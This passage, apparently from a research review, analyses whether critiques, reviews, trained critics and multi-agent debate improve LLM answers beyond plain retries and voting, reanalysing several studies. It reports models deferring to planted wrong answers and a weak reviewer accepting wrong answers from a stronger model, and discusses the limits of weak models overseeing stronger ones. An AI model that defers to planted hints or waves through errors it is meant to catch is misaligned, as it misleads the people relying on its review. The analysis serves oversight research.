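The content effect of 4.5 points on GPQA comes from 23 questions, of which GPT-5-mini answered 16 correctly only with the real draft and 7 only with the empty one. The 95% interval is about −0.2 to +9.3 points, so the data rule out a content effect of 14.6 points but not one that accounts for half of the total gain.

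Pooling the four multiple-choice rows gives a more precise estimate. Of the 1,298 questions, strong reviewers got 97 right only with the real draft and another 97 right only with the empty one. The average effect of a weak draft's content is therefore within about two percentage points of zero.

An average effect of zero can hide help on some questions and harm on others. Ning and colleagues publish enough counts to separate the questions by whether the draft was right. The table gives the percentage of questions in each group that the stronger reviewer answered correctly, pooled over both pairs.

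| Task and draft | Questions | Real draft | Empty draft | No draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, draft right | 296 | 73.6 | 67.9 | 69.9 |
| Multiple choice, draft wrong | 1,002 | 37.1 | 38.8 | 38.8 |
| Code, draft right | 833 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 61.8 |
| Code, draft wrong | 1,275 | 70.2 | 79.3 | 45.7 |

On multiple-choice questions, seeing the draft raised reviewers' accuracy by about six points when the draft was right and lowered it slightly, by a margin within the noise, when the draft was wrong. If reviewers found errors by reading the draft, seeing it should have helped when it was wrong. The first GPQA row is a small exception, where GPT-5-mini correctly answered 51 of the 76 questions with wrong drafts when it could see the draft, and 45 with either an empty draft or no draft.

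Farmanfarmaian (2026), in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, found a stronger version of this pattern when one small model read four earlier solutions to a competition mathematics problem. When all four were wrong, the model scored 15.5%, compared with 27.7% when it solved the problem afresh. When at least two were right, it scored 88.7%, compared with 59.7% afresh, though a plain vote among the four solutions scored 96.0%. The model wrote about 1,700 tokens when all four solutions were wrong, compared with 8,300 for a fresh attempt, so it may have relied on them instead of working through the problem.

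### Why an empty program beat a real one

For LiveCodeBench, the empty draft was a stub, a few lines of valid Python with no algorithm. In both pairs, the reviewer did better with the stub than with the weak model's program. Wrong programs lowered the reviewer's score by about nine points relative to the stub, while right ones made no difference. In the first pair, the overall loss grew from 0.6 points on easy problems to 5.1 on hard ones. Ning and colleagues suggest that the reviewer edits a brittle program instead of rebuilding it, much as Verma's models copied their own failed programs.

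The scaffold effects of 25.9 and 42.9 points are harder to trust because the no-draft scores they start from are suspiciously low. GPT-5-mini solved 61.1% of the problems directly and Gemini Flash 43.1%. In Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026), an independent leaderboard, the same models score 86.6% and 85.6%, and Artificial Analysis' *LiveCodeBench Benchmark* puts Gemini Flash at 90.8% with reasoning on. Ning and colleagues attribute the gains to reviewers completing and repairing anything that looks like code, but the models' scores with the stub, 87.0% and 86.0%, are roughly their normal level. The test sets and prompts differ, but Ning and colleagues used only public tests, which should be easier to pass than the hidden tests Vals AI uses.

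The counts by draft support the same conclusion. When answering directly, the stronger models failed 38% of the problems that the weaker ones had just solved with the same prompt. When given a stub that contains no algorithm, they failed 2.5%, so lack of ability can't explain the higher failure rate. GPT-4o-mini's direct score of about 28% was close to its 26.4% on the Vals AI leaderboard, and it gained nothing from the stub as a reviewer.

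The most likely cause is some failure specific to the direct prompt, such as programs that have a sound algorithm but mishandle input or output. The models may also have reasoned for less time. Ning and colleagues showed that the stub's function name was not responsible, because a fully generic stub scored 86.4% and 85.1%. But both stubs came with the review instruction, and no condition tested the stub or the instruction alone. Sorting the failed programs by type of error would help identify the cause.

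If Gemini Flash had matched its leaderboard score of 85.6% without a draft, the second pair's gain would split into about +57 points from re-solving, +0.4 from the scaffold and −7.9 from content. The results for code would then look much like those for multiple choice, apart from the harm done by weak drafts. That harm doesn't depend on the direct prompt, because the real and empty drafts came with the same instruction.

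### An empty draft that names an answer

The multiple-choice placeholder has two openly generic sentences followed by an answer letter from A to D. A fixed rule assigns the letter regardless of the question, so on a four-option question it is wrong three times in four.

Another model's answer can sway a model even when no reasoning supports it. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) took questions that models had answered correctly and added a sentence saying that another AI assistant had chosen a particular wrong option. Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched to that option in 1.3% of cases and Qwen3-32B in 18.1%, with GPT-5.4 and Gemma in between. Adding a neutral sentence instead did not lower accuracy. They had turned extended reasoning off, but reasoning models are susceptible too. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) counted 10,276 answers that planted hints had changed across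 12 reasoning models. When Farmanfarmaian replaced the earlier solutions with solutions to unrelated problems, accuracy fell 16.4 points below that of a fresh attempt, and 104 of the 192 wrong answers matched one of the irrelevant answers shown.

If the letter lowered the empty-draft score, the estimated content effect is too high. Comparing the real draft with no draft gives a rough check, although removing the draft also changes the prompt. In this comparison, the first GPQA effect falls from 4.5 to 3.0 points. With the roles swapped, the two GPQA effects fall from 14.6 to 9.6 and from 26.8 to 23.2, so the contrast between weak and strong drafts remains. Using a blank instead of the letter would have avoided the problem.

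### Varying the critic

Ning and colleagues removed the content of a draft, not of a critique. Their multiple-choice reviewers wrote only two reasons and a letter, with no separate critique to act on. In the ladder of four conditions, their content effect would count as part of the exposure effect, because it measures the value of seeing the earlier attempt. Their null result therefore doesn't show whether a written critique helps. Experiments that add a stronger model as critic or reviser should still use their control, which is to have that model also answer alone.

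An indirect way to test whether the gain comes from the critique's content is to change only the critic. If it does, a better critic should raise the gain. Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, split the loop among a generator, a critic and a refiner, and varied the size of one at a time while keeping the other two at the largest size. The first three columns of figures give the gap between the best and worst scores across six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The last column gives the average gain from adding the smallest critic to direct revision in two sets of pipelines. Figures for the story task use its own rating scale, and the others are in percentage points.

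| Task | Generator varied | Critic varied | Refiner varied | Smallest critic against none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting plans | 16.0 | 9.0 | 32.0 | 9.7, 10.3 |
| News summaries | 10.0 | 8.0 | 23.4 | 4.6, 5.2 |
| Logic puzzles | 8.7 | 3.9 | 13.4 | 8.0, 7.9 |
| Faster programs | 28.0 | 4.0 | 50.0 | 9.0, 11.1 |
| Story sentences | 2.8 | 0.6 | 5.6 | 3.7, 4.0 |

The critic's size mattered least on every task, but this is only weak evidence against critique content as the source of the gains, because the critiques varied so little. In samples the researchers graded by hand, critiques from the smallest and largest critics rarely differed much in quality. On logic puzzles, 64% of the small critic's comments and 70% of the large one's were free of misleading advice. The large critic's main advantage was finding additional errors, which the refiner often failed to use. Moreover, on meeting plans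 and summaries, the spread between critics was roughly as large as the gain from having a critic at all.

Yang and colleagues conclude from the last column that extra computation alone can't explain the benefit. Without a placebo critique, though, the gain could come from having any text in the feedback slot. Their prompt for the programming task gives some reason to wonder about this, because its sample critique faults a slow line that the sample draft had already replaced.

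Their results are evidence against the idea that the refiner simply solves the problem again. Changing the generator that wrote the draft moved a 32-billion-parameter refiner's scores by 16 points on meeting plans and 28 on programs, which would not have happened if the refiner had ignored the draft. The refiner's own ability mattered even more. In 12 of 30 Qwen settings, the revised answer was worse on average than the first. The researchers read 50 cases in which the smallest refiner had made the answer worse, and the critique was not misleading in 41 of them.

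The choice of critic can make a clear difference when the critics differ more in ability. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026), Gemini Flash Lite solved 52 of 100 olympiad problems. Three reviewers each checked the same answers, and Flash Lite revised the ones each reviewer rejected. Its score rose to 58 when it reviewed its own answers, a gain within the noise, and to 64 when gpt-oss-20b reviewed them. It stayed at 52 with Llama-3.1-8B, which could solve almost none of the problems.

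The better reviewer, gpt-oss-20b, had an advantage mainly because it judged more accurately whether an answer was right. Flash Lite rejected 18 of its own 52 right answers, while gpt-oss-20b rejected only one of them. When Flash Lite changed a wrong answer after a rejection, the new answer was right in 12 of 24 cases after gpt-oss-20b's critique and in 9 of 32 after its own. These are too few cases to establish whether the two models differed in how well they diagnosed errors.

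Tanveer did not run blind retries, but the earlier formula for an imperfect checker gives a rough idea of what they could achieve. The better reviewer caught 27 of 48 wrong answers. If every problem were equally hard, replacing each rejected answer with a fresh one would gain

$$0.52\times0.48\times\left(\frac{27}{48}-\frac{1}{52}\right)\approx 0.136$$

or 13.6 points, slightly more than the 12 observed. The real figure would be lower, because most of the rejected answers come from harder problems. Even so, the verdicts could account for much of the gain without any help from the written critiques.

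Accurate verdicts don't guarantee repairs either. In *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026), a dedicated reviewer's warnings were right 86% of the time, compared with 64% in a group discussion among models. The dedicated reviewer still led to fewer repairs, because its correct critiques less often changed the answer that went forward. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) distinguishes noticing an error from correcting it. According to Tanveer, its models replaced a wrong answer with another wrong one in 53% to 94% of cases.

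### When the reviewer is weaker than the author

A human supervisor or a trusted small model will often be less capable than the system it checks. In most of Ning and colleagues' main results, the reviewer is instead the stronger model. A large gain in that setup is weak evidence that the reviewer found errors, because a stronger model would have improved the score by answering without the draft.

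When the weaker model reviews the stronger model's draft, re-solving lowers the score. In the first code pair, re-solving lost 7.3 points, but the scaffold alone added 9.2. On multiple choice, the scaffold also lowered the score, so only the draft's content could make up the loss. Strong drafts did help weak reviewers. On GPQA, GPT-4o-mini scored 34.3% alone and 57.6% after reading Gemini Flash's drafts, but 89.9% of those drafts were right before the review. In all four multiple-choice settings, accepting every draft unread would have scored higher than the weaker reviewer did. On code, review improved the strong model's drafts by 5.1 and 7.9 points, but those drafts were written under the direct prompt, so the reviewers may mostly have fixed formatting.

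A large content effect is therefore not enough to show oversight. If GPT-4o-mini had copied every answer from Gemini Flash, it would have scored 89.9% and its content effect would have more than doubled, to 59 points, even if it found no errors. To show that a weak reviewer finds errors, an experimenter has to count how many wrong drafts it corrects and how many correct drafts it makes wrong. The same applies to weak judges of strong models. In Tanveer's experiment, Llama-3.1-8B made no correct answers wrong, but it accepted 46 of the 48 wrong answers, often restating the faulty reasoning in polished language.

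## Training on critiques: matched against mismatched text

Developers can improve a critic by training it instead of replacing it with a larger model. Because critiques are hard to grade directly, several methods grade the revisions that follow them. Another model revises its answer after reading the critique, and the critic earns a reward if the revision is good. But the revision might have been good whatever the critique contained, so the critic can earn a reward for a critique that didn't help.

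### Rewarding the critic for the revision

*Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces refinement-oriented critique optimisation (RCO). The critic writes four critiques of each first answer. The model that wrote the answer, which does not change during training, then writes five revisions from each critique. A judge model compares every revision with the first answer twice, once in each order, and scores the revision 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. A critique's utility is the average of its ten scores, and training makes high-utility critiques more likely.

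*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes CTRL, a similar method for computer programs. The critic first learns to imitate critiques written by a model that could see the test results. It then trains by reinforcement learning, with a reward whenever the revised program passes every test. After training, it must work from the program alone.

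Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, found that when they rewarded a mathematics critic only for the revision, it got better at recognising either right or wrong answers and worse at recognising the other kind. When the reward was for a correct revision, the critic became cautious, protecting right answers but fixing few wrong ones. When the reward was mainly for fixes, the critic also caused more right answers to be changed to wrong ones. Xi and colleagues therefore first rewarded the critic for correctly judging the initial answer, then added the reward for revisions in a second stage.

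### The retry term in the reward

Take a single first answer. Let *b* be the chance that a revision succeeds when the model revises directly, with no critique, and let *u*(*c*) be the chance after it reads critique *c*. Success can mean passing the tests, being right or beating the first answer, depending on the method. Then

$$u(c)=b+d(c)$$

where *b* is the retry term, covering both the new attempt and the sight of the old one, and *d*(*c*) is whatever the critique adds or takes away.

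CTRL samples a group of critiques of the same answer and one revision for each. Critique *i* receives the training signal

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{s}$$

where *R_i* is 1 if its revision succeeded and 0 otherwise, and *R̄* and *s* are the group's mean and standard deviation. The expected value of *R_i* − *R̄* is *d*(*c_i*) minus the group's average *d*, so *b* cancels. It still affects the size of the signal through *s*, and an answer whose revisions all succeed or all fail teaches the critic nothing.

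RCO compares critiques through a different formula. It trains the critic until the log-probability of each critique has risen by

$$\frac{u(c_i)}{\beta}-\log\frac1N\sum_{j}e^{u(c_j)/\beta}=\frac{d(c_i)}{\beta}-\log\frac1N\sum_{j}e^{d(c_j)/\beta}$$

where *N* is the number of critiques and *β* controls how far the critic may move from its starting point. Replacing *u* with *b* + *d* adds *b*/*β* to both terms on the left, so *b* cancels exactly.

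The retry term returns when researchers report the improvement over the first answer. With *F* for the first answer's score and bars for averages over the test set, the headline gain is

$$\bar u-F=(\bar b-F)+\bar d$$

When success means beating the first answer, *F* is 50%, the score of two equally good answers.

Xi and colleagues also tried a reward that subtracts the first answer's score from the revision's. This doesn't remove the retry term, because the first answer's score is the same for every critique of that answer and doesn't measure what direct revision would have achieved. If training compares critiques of the same answer, the subtraction should make no difference. In their ablation, training with and without the subtraction gave similar accuracy on MATH (48.2% and 48.6%), but the results differed by seven questions on AQuA, a smaller multiple-choice test.

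Even with *b* removed, *d* does not isolate the content effect, because it compares the critique with no critique rather than with a placebo. Comparing the critic before and after training, with the same first answers and the same reviser, is a fairly clean test of the training itself, because *b* is then the same in both measurements.

### What revision achieves without a critic

Of the three studies, only Yu and colleagues' includes direct revision in its main results. With GPT-4 as judge, direct revision scored 72.6 against the first answer, on a scale where 50 is parity. Revisions based on critiques from five untrained critics scored between 63.6 and 75.8, with an average of 70.7, so on average these critiques were no better than having no critique. After the same critics were trained, the scores were between 78.8 and 84.3. The highest score is 34.3 points above parity, of which direct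 revision accounts for 22.6 and the critique for 11.7.

The critic's reward also matters. Yu and colleagues trained the same five critics to write critiques that a judge model preferred, regardless of the revisions they led to. These critics averaged 73.3, barely more than direct revision. Human evaluators preferred such critiques to those of the other baselines, but the resulting revisions were of comparable quality.

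Accuracy is a more reliable measure than GPT-4's preference. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with the best critic, Llama-3-8B, averaged over five models that wrote the answers. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects.

| Benchmark | First answer | Direct revision | Untrained critic | Trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 42.1 | 54.4 | 58.1 | 71.0 |
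| MATH | 17.1 | 22.9 | 25.4 | 32.3 |
| MMLU | 52.5 | 54.8 | 59.4 | 67.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 27.7 | 29.6 | 25.5 | 30.1 |
| MBPP | 35.8 | 37.2 | 39.3 | 41.1 |

Direct revision produces 12 of the 29 points gained on GSM8K, only 2 of the 15 on MMLU, and nearly all of the small gain on GPQA Diamond. The trained critic therefore improves on direct revision on most of these tests, but it may do so by solving the problem itself and putting the solution in its critique. Three of the five models that wrote the answers were older Llama-2 models. In GPT-4's comparisons, the Llama-3-8B critic added 24 points over direct revision for the weakest of the five, Llama-2-7B, and only 1.6 for the strongest, Llama-3-70B.

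The results for Llama-3-70B matter most for oversight, because all five critics were much smaller than the model they critiqued. Direct revision scored 87.5. Every untrained critic lowered this score, to between 71.4 and 82.9, while every trained critic raised it, to between 89.1 and 93.6. Once trained, even Llama-2-7B added 4.6 points, though it is unlikely to have solved many problems that the larger model got wrong. The scores reflect GPT-4's preferences, so some of the improvement may be stylistic.

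CTRL's main result is a rise from 7.88% to 11.76% on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. Xie and colleagues modelled blind resampling in a simulation, but their main tables compare the critics only with one another and with the first answer. The untrained critic still provides a useful bound. With its critiques, the score reached 8.36%, so the retry and the untrained critique together added 0.48 points, and training the critic added the other 3.40. The trained critic led to corrections on 4.73% of problems and new errors on 0.85%, compared with 2.30% and 1.82% for the untrained critic. Each critique ends with a verdict, so better verdicts could explain part of both changes.

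Training the critic did not help in every setting. When GPT-4o wrote and revised the programs, training the critic raised the CodeContests score from 20.24% to 23.03% but lowered the LiveCodeBench score from 35.36% to 33.39%.

*Critique-RL* uses the first answer as its "no critic" baseline. On MATH, a model with 3 billion parameters scored 36.9% on its first answers. Revision after critiques from a critic trained only by supervised fine-tuning raised the score to 44.2%. The next stage, which trained the critic's verdicts, raised it to 45.9%, and a second stage raised it to 48.6%. The critiques may account for little of the initial 7.3-point gain, because the reviser had itself trained on 12,000 examples of revision. The remaining 4.4 points come from changes to the critic, at least partly from better verdicts, whose accuracy rose from 66.5% to 82.8% over the two stages.

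Xi and colleagues also compared a vote over revised answers with a vote over three times as many fresh ones, since each revised answer requires three texts (an answer, a critique and a revision). The revised answers did better on MATH. Mirzaei found no such advantage for untrained self-critique. Xi's comparison supports the trained loop as a whole, but it does not show whether the critique adds anything beyond what a model trained to revise directly would achieve.

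### Swapping the reflections during training

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SRPO*, ran a more direct test of content, in which the model has no second attempt when it is scored. Their method trains a model on its own reflections:

1. The model attempts a problem and learns the outcome.
2. It writes a reflection of two to five bullet points on what went wrong or right.
3. It answers the problem again without seeing the reflection.
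4. The same model, now with the reflection placed before the question, acts as a teacher and scores every token of that answer.

If *x* is the question, *p* the reflection and *π* the model's probability, the score for token *a_t* is

$$r_t=\log\pi(a_t\mid p,x,a_{<t})-\log\pi(a_t\mid x,a_{<t})$$

A token's score is positive when the reflection makes the token more likely, and training reinforces tokens with above-average scores. At test time the model gets no reflection or feedback, so a reflection can help only through what the model learned from it.

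The controls change the text in the teacher's prompt, and only during training. In the mismatched condition, each problem gets a reflection on another problem from the same batch, and the researchers kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 10%. Other conditions shuffle the words within each sentence, reorder the bullet points, or replace the reflection with a generic template or a statement of only whether the earlier attempt was correct. The table gives the percentage of AIME 2024 problems and WebShop tasks solved, averaged over five training runs.

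| Text in the teacher's prompt | AIME 2024 | WebShop | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched reflection | 73.3 | 64.7 | 92 |
| Generic template | 67.8 | 57.2 | 85 |
| Outcome only | 67.2 | 56.8 | 12 |
| Shuffled bullet points | 66.8 | 56.1 | 92 |
| Mismatched reflection | 66.5 | 55.8 | 92 |
| Shuffled words | 66.2 | 55.4 | 92 |
| No reflection | 65.8 | 54.2 | 0 |

The effect of the reflections' content, measured as the gain from training with matched rather than mismatched text, is 6.8 points on AIME and 8.9 on WebShop. A bare verdict on the outcome adds only 1.4 and 2.6 points over training without a reflection, so most of the benefit comes from the rest of the text. Mismatched reflections scored slightly higher than no reflection on both tasks, so there is no sign that they misled the teacher enough to do net harm, which would have made the matched ones look better than they were.

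This experiment is one of the few that control for relevance, length and word order together, and it found a consistent pattern on two very different tasks. Several details still make it hard to say what produced the effect. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a gain of 6.8 points is about two problems. Using five training runs reduces the effect of randomness in training, but it doesn't show how the method would do on other problems. The WebShop result is more reliable because WebShop has thousands of tasks.

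It is also puzzling that the score in the arm without reflections rose from 45.0 at the starting checkpoint to 65.8. With no reflection, the teacher and the student have the same prompt, so *r_t* is zero and the formula gives the model nothing to learn. Something else in the training must have produced the 20.8-point gain, which is nearly three times what the matched reflections added. If that factor had different effects in different arms, the comparison would not isolate the effect of the text.

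Shuffling the bullets lowered the AIME score by 6.5 points, almost as much as replacing the reflection with one about another problem. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the model relies on coherent reasoning and doesn't just pick out keywords. But a reordered list of two to five bullets contains the same information, and a random order leaves a two-bullet list unchanged half the time, so it is surprising that shuffling would remove nearly all of the benefit.

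The matched reflections may also reveal the correct answer. In the paper's case study, the prompt for the reflection includes the right answer and an instruction not to reveal it. In another example, a reflection on a triangle problem ends by calculating the area that the problem asks for. A teacher that sees this text would favour the right answer even if the reflection had identified no mistake. The reflection in the case study does not leak the answer. The question is how many whole ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan, and the model endorses a total of 20 in its reflection, although the prompt gave the answer as 0.

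### A shuffle in a trading agent

In *AEL*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) shuffled the reflections of an agent that divides a portfolio among ten shares. The language model's weights stay fixed, but the agent learns which past episodes to retrieve. After each block of episodes, the model writes a reflection diagnosing the results, which goes into the prompt for the next block. In the shuffled condition, the reflection comes from another block of the same run.

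The performance measure was the Sharpe ratio, which divides average return by its volatility. Over five runs, the agent scored 2.13 (standard deviation 0.47) with its own reflections and 1.54 (standard deviation 0.71) with shuffled ones. Xu and colleagues call this drop of 0.59 their cleanest evidence that the content of the reflections matters. But they also describe 1.54 as "only marginally better" than the 1.68 they report for an agent with memory and no reflections, so either the description or one of the figures must be wrong.

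If the figures are right, real reflections raised the memory-only agent's result by 0.45 and shuffled ones lowered it by 0.14. About a quarter of the apparent effect of content would then be harm from misleading text. This is plausible in trading, where a diagnosis of a falling market could lead to bad decisions in a rising one, but the test period was only 28 episodes long and the results are too noisy to establish it. Xu and colleagues report a p-value of 0.38 for the difference between the full agent and the memory-only one, and a similar test on their summary figures gives about 0.17 for real against shuffled reflections.

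Besides diagnosing past decisions, the reflections contained recent market data. The model that wrote them saw sector returns and volatility measures that the trading prompt did not include. Shuffling the reflections therefore also replaced this data with data from another period, which could lower trading returns even if the diagnoses were useless.

### Testing whether a trained model reads the feedback

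Researchers can also swap the text after training. In *RLEF* (2024), Gehring and colleagues trained models to write programs over several turns, showing them reports of test failures between attempts. They then gave the trained models reports from unrelated problems, which they produced by choosing another problem at random and running one of its incorrect solutions on that problem's public tests. The model still got another attempt only when its own program had failed the real tests.

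This design changes the diagnosis but keeps the retry and the verdict fixed, so it tests whether the trained model depends on the report's content. Like other designs that shuffle feedback, it can't separate the effect of losing useful information from the harm of adding false information. False reports may be especially harmful to a model trained on accurate ones, since it has learned to rely on them. In *SRPO*, by contrast, the mismatched text was present throughout training, so the model had a chance to learn that it was useless.

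### Why training may bring out an effect that prompting hides

Models may need practice before critiques are useful to them. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, untrained critiques were on average no better than direct revision, while trained ones were clearly better. Most of the program-repair experiments that found little or no difference between real feedback and a placebo used models without such practice. But training doesn't guarantee an effect. In a test of only 40 tasks, İşcan's adapter trained on real error content did no better than one trained on shuffled errors.

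Training can also accumulate effects that are too small to see in a single test. If a good critique raises the chance of a successful revision from 50% to 53%, an experiment on a few dozen tasks will almost certainly fail to detect it. RCO trains each critic on about 320,000 judgments of revisions, and over that many judgments a small but consistent advantage can change the critic's behavior.

The position of the text may also matter. SRPO places the reflection before the question and leaves out the failed attempt. When Liu and colleagues let reflections build up in an ongoing context, the score fell from 73.3 to 66.3 on AIME and from 64.7 to 52.8 on WebShop. This fits Verma's finding that small models do worse when their failed programs are in the context. That loss can hide the benefit of a diagnosis in a prompted loop.

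A less encouraging explanation is that training gives the critic access to correct answers. CTRL uses test suites, Critique-RL uses an answer key, and at least some of SRPO's reflections came from prompts that included the answer. Their content effects may partly measure the value of that supervision, which isn't available for tasks that no one can check. RCO is the exception because it needs only a judge's preference between two answers. When the Llama-3-8B critic judged the revisions itself during training, it still reached 82.6, ten points above direct revision. That final score was again based on GPT-4's preferences, so it is unclear how much of the advantage would remain if the revisions were checked for correctness.

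## Multi-agent debate against a plain vote

Other models can also supply the criticism while working on the same question themselves. In *multi-agent debate*, several models, or several copies of one model, first answer independently. Each then reads the others' answers and reasoning next to its own and answers again. After a fixed number of rounds, the group's answer is the one that most of its members give. (Debates decided by an outside judge are the subject of the next section.)

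Three models debating for three rounds produce nine answers instead of one, which can improve the group's result in three ways. With more answers, it is more likely that at least one of them is right. The vote can then select that answer. The debate may also lead a model to correct a wrong answer, which is the only one of these gains that requires the models to read each other's answers.

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) isolated the effect of debate by taking a vote on the agents' first answers, before any agent had read another's. They used five copies of a small model on seven benchmarks, from arithmetic to medical questions. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

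| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Vote on the five first answers | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Two rounds of debate, then a vote | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Three rounds | 71.1 | 67.9 |
| Five rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |

The vote did better than every length of debate, although it used only the answers given before the debate began. For Qwen, the gap comes from one set of 100 arithmetic questions, on which the vote scored 99% and the two-round debate 76%. On the other six benchmarks, that debate averaged 73.4% and the vote 73.2%. For Llama, the vote still leads by 2.5 points when the arithmetic questions are left out.

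### Why counting answers leaves belief unchanged

Choi and colleagues explain the result with a mathematical model of debate:

1. For each possible answer, an agent holds a positive number, which works like a tally of votes it has already seen. Its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total. (The tallies are the parameters of a *Dirichlet distribution*, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a set of proportions.)
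2. The agent draws a set of proportions from this distribution and then draws its answer from those proportions. Overall, it gives each answer with a probability equal to its belief.
3. It reads the group's answers, including its own, and adds one to the matching tally for each.
4. It answers again from the new tallies.

Suppose an agent's tallies add up to *S* and its belief in the right answer is *p*. It reads *n* answers, of which *c* are right, so its new belief is (*Sp* + *c*)/(*S* + *n*). If the agents it reads also hold an average belief of *p*, the expected value of *c* is *np*, and

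$$E[p_{\text{new}}]=\frac{Sp+np}{S+n}=p$$

A *martingale* is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. Some debates move towards the right answer and others away from it, but the average belief does not change.

In a small example of the effect on the vote, three identical agents choose between a right and a wrong answer. Each starts with tallies of 3 for right and 2 for wrong, so *p* is 0.6. After the first round, all three add the same answers to their tallies.

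| Right answers in round one | Probability | New tallies (right, wrong) | New belief | Chance that the next vote is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.216 | 6, 2 | 0.750 | 0.844 |
| 2 | 0.432 | 5, 3 | 0.625 | 0.684 |
| 1 | 0.288 | 4, 4 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0 | 0.064 | 3, 5 | 0.375 | 0.316 |

The new beliefs, weighted by probability, average exactly 0.6. The second vote is right 64.2% of the time, slightly less often than a vote on the first answers (64.8%), because agents that have read the same answers tend to make the same mistakes. The debate has used six answers by then, while a vote on only five independent answers would be right 68.3% of the time.

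The result depends on two assumptions. The first is symmetry, which means that an agent's belief must equal the average belief of the agents it reads, as it does when identical agents all read each other. The second is that every answer adds one to a tally, so a flawless proof counts for no more than a guess. This second assumption leaves out the reasoning that debate is supposed to contribute. The theorem therefore proves that debate adds nothing on average if models treat each other's answers as votes, but it can't prove that they do.

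Choi and colleagues report that the agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round. Arithmetic looks like an exception. After three rounds, the Qwen agents' group answer was right on 67% of the questions, compared with 81.4% for a single agent. If the agents mostly agreed by then, their average accuracy must have fallen.

The researchers also tried to bias the debate towards correct answers. When they froze an agent's answer as soon as it was right, accuracy on formal logic after five rounds rose from 50.0% to 68.3%, but this requires an answer key. Without a key, they let agents keep any answer that matched the previous majority, or made them switch to the majority answer 30% of the time. Either rule raised the accuracy of Qwen's two-round debate to 76.3%, still slightly below a plain vote.

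### When one right answer can win

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, prove a rival theorem, under which debate beats a vote on the first answers. In their model, each answer comes from a "latent concept", meaning an interpretation of the task. An agent that reads the answers *z*₁ to *z_n* to a task *x* updates its belief in each concept *θ* by Bayes' rule:

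$$P(\theta\mid x,z_1,\dots,z_n)\;\propto\;P(\theta)\,P(x\mid\theta)\prod_{j=1}^{n}P(z_j\mid\theta)$$

Here an answer carries more weight if it is much more likely under one concept than under the others. The theorem assumes that the true concept produces right answers more often than any false one, that it also makes the task more likely, and that no agent rules it out in advance. It also assumes that answers are independent given the concept, and that at least one first answer, which Hu and colleagues call the seed, fits the true concept best.

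Suppose a question has two interpretations that are equally plausible at first. One agent gives the right answer, with reasoning that is 20 times likelier under the true interpretation. Two agents give a wrong answer, each with reasoning that is 3 times likelier under the false one. The odds are 20 to 9 in favour of the true interpretation, so the right answer wins even though only one agent gave it. Under Choi's rule, the wrong answer would have gained two votes and the right answer one.

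But if the two right answers have the weak arguments and the single wrong answer has the strong one, the debate overturns a correct majority with the same odds. The listed conditions allow this case. Under this model, debate does better than voting only if right answers tend to come with more convincing reasoning than wrong ones.

Independence is also doubtful for copies of one model, which often make the same mistake for the same reason. The formula would count that mistake several times. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) uses a similar model of debate, in which repeated or mutually consistent answers quickly dominate, so debate can amplify a shared error as easily as a shared insight.

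Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, treat the two theorems as describing different situations. Debate is neutral when the agents are symmetric, and it can correct errors when one of them has an especially informative answer. In their method, a leading model consults one other model at a time, and only when the probabilities of its own answer tokens indicate low confidence. They prove that this improves accuracy if seeing a right answer from another model makes the leading model more accurate, an assumption that has to be tested by experiment.

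### Nine answers, debated or counted

A debate uses more computation than a vote on the agents' first answers. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) removed that advantage by comparing a three-round debate among three agents with a vote on nine independent answers from the same model. They tested 23 open-weight models, the largest with 109 billion parameters, on 100 problems per task. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

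| Task | Single answer | Debate | Vote of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| MMLU | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |

On the three tasks with room for improvement, debate beat a single answer by 3.3 to 6.6 points, but it did not beat a vote among nine answers. The vote led by 2.3 points on CommonsenseQA, and the other differences were within the noise. Both methods generated about the same number of tokens, but debate processed 3.4 times as many in total because agents reread each other's answers. Mirzaei's equal-budget comparison, which included both debate and self-critique, also found no reliable advantage over a vote.

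Reading other answers did help individual agents. Ferreira and colleagues found that agents changed from wrong to right in 7.6% of cases and from right to wrong in 4.0%. Argument could explain this gain, but so could copying. An agent that copies the majority raises its own accuracy to that of the vote (from 0.6 to 0.648 in the example above), but the next vote counts the same majority again, so the group's accuracy doesn't improve.

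Copying can't be the whole explanation. In ten teams of mixed models, group accuracy rose from 84.6% on the first answers to 87.2% after one exchange, then stayed flat through five rounds. The exchange must have changed some majorities or broken some ties. Argument may therefore improve on a vote over the same first answers, but a vote over more answers does equally well.

A technical fault also nearly led this study to understate debate's performance. Some models reason at such length that the transcript filled their context window, the maximum amount of text they can process at once. They then returned empty answers, which the scorer marked wrong. In one comparison, debate initially trailed the vote by 1.84 points, but the gap shrank to 0.06 after the researchers reran the affected cases with a larger window.

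### Mixed teams and wrong majorities

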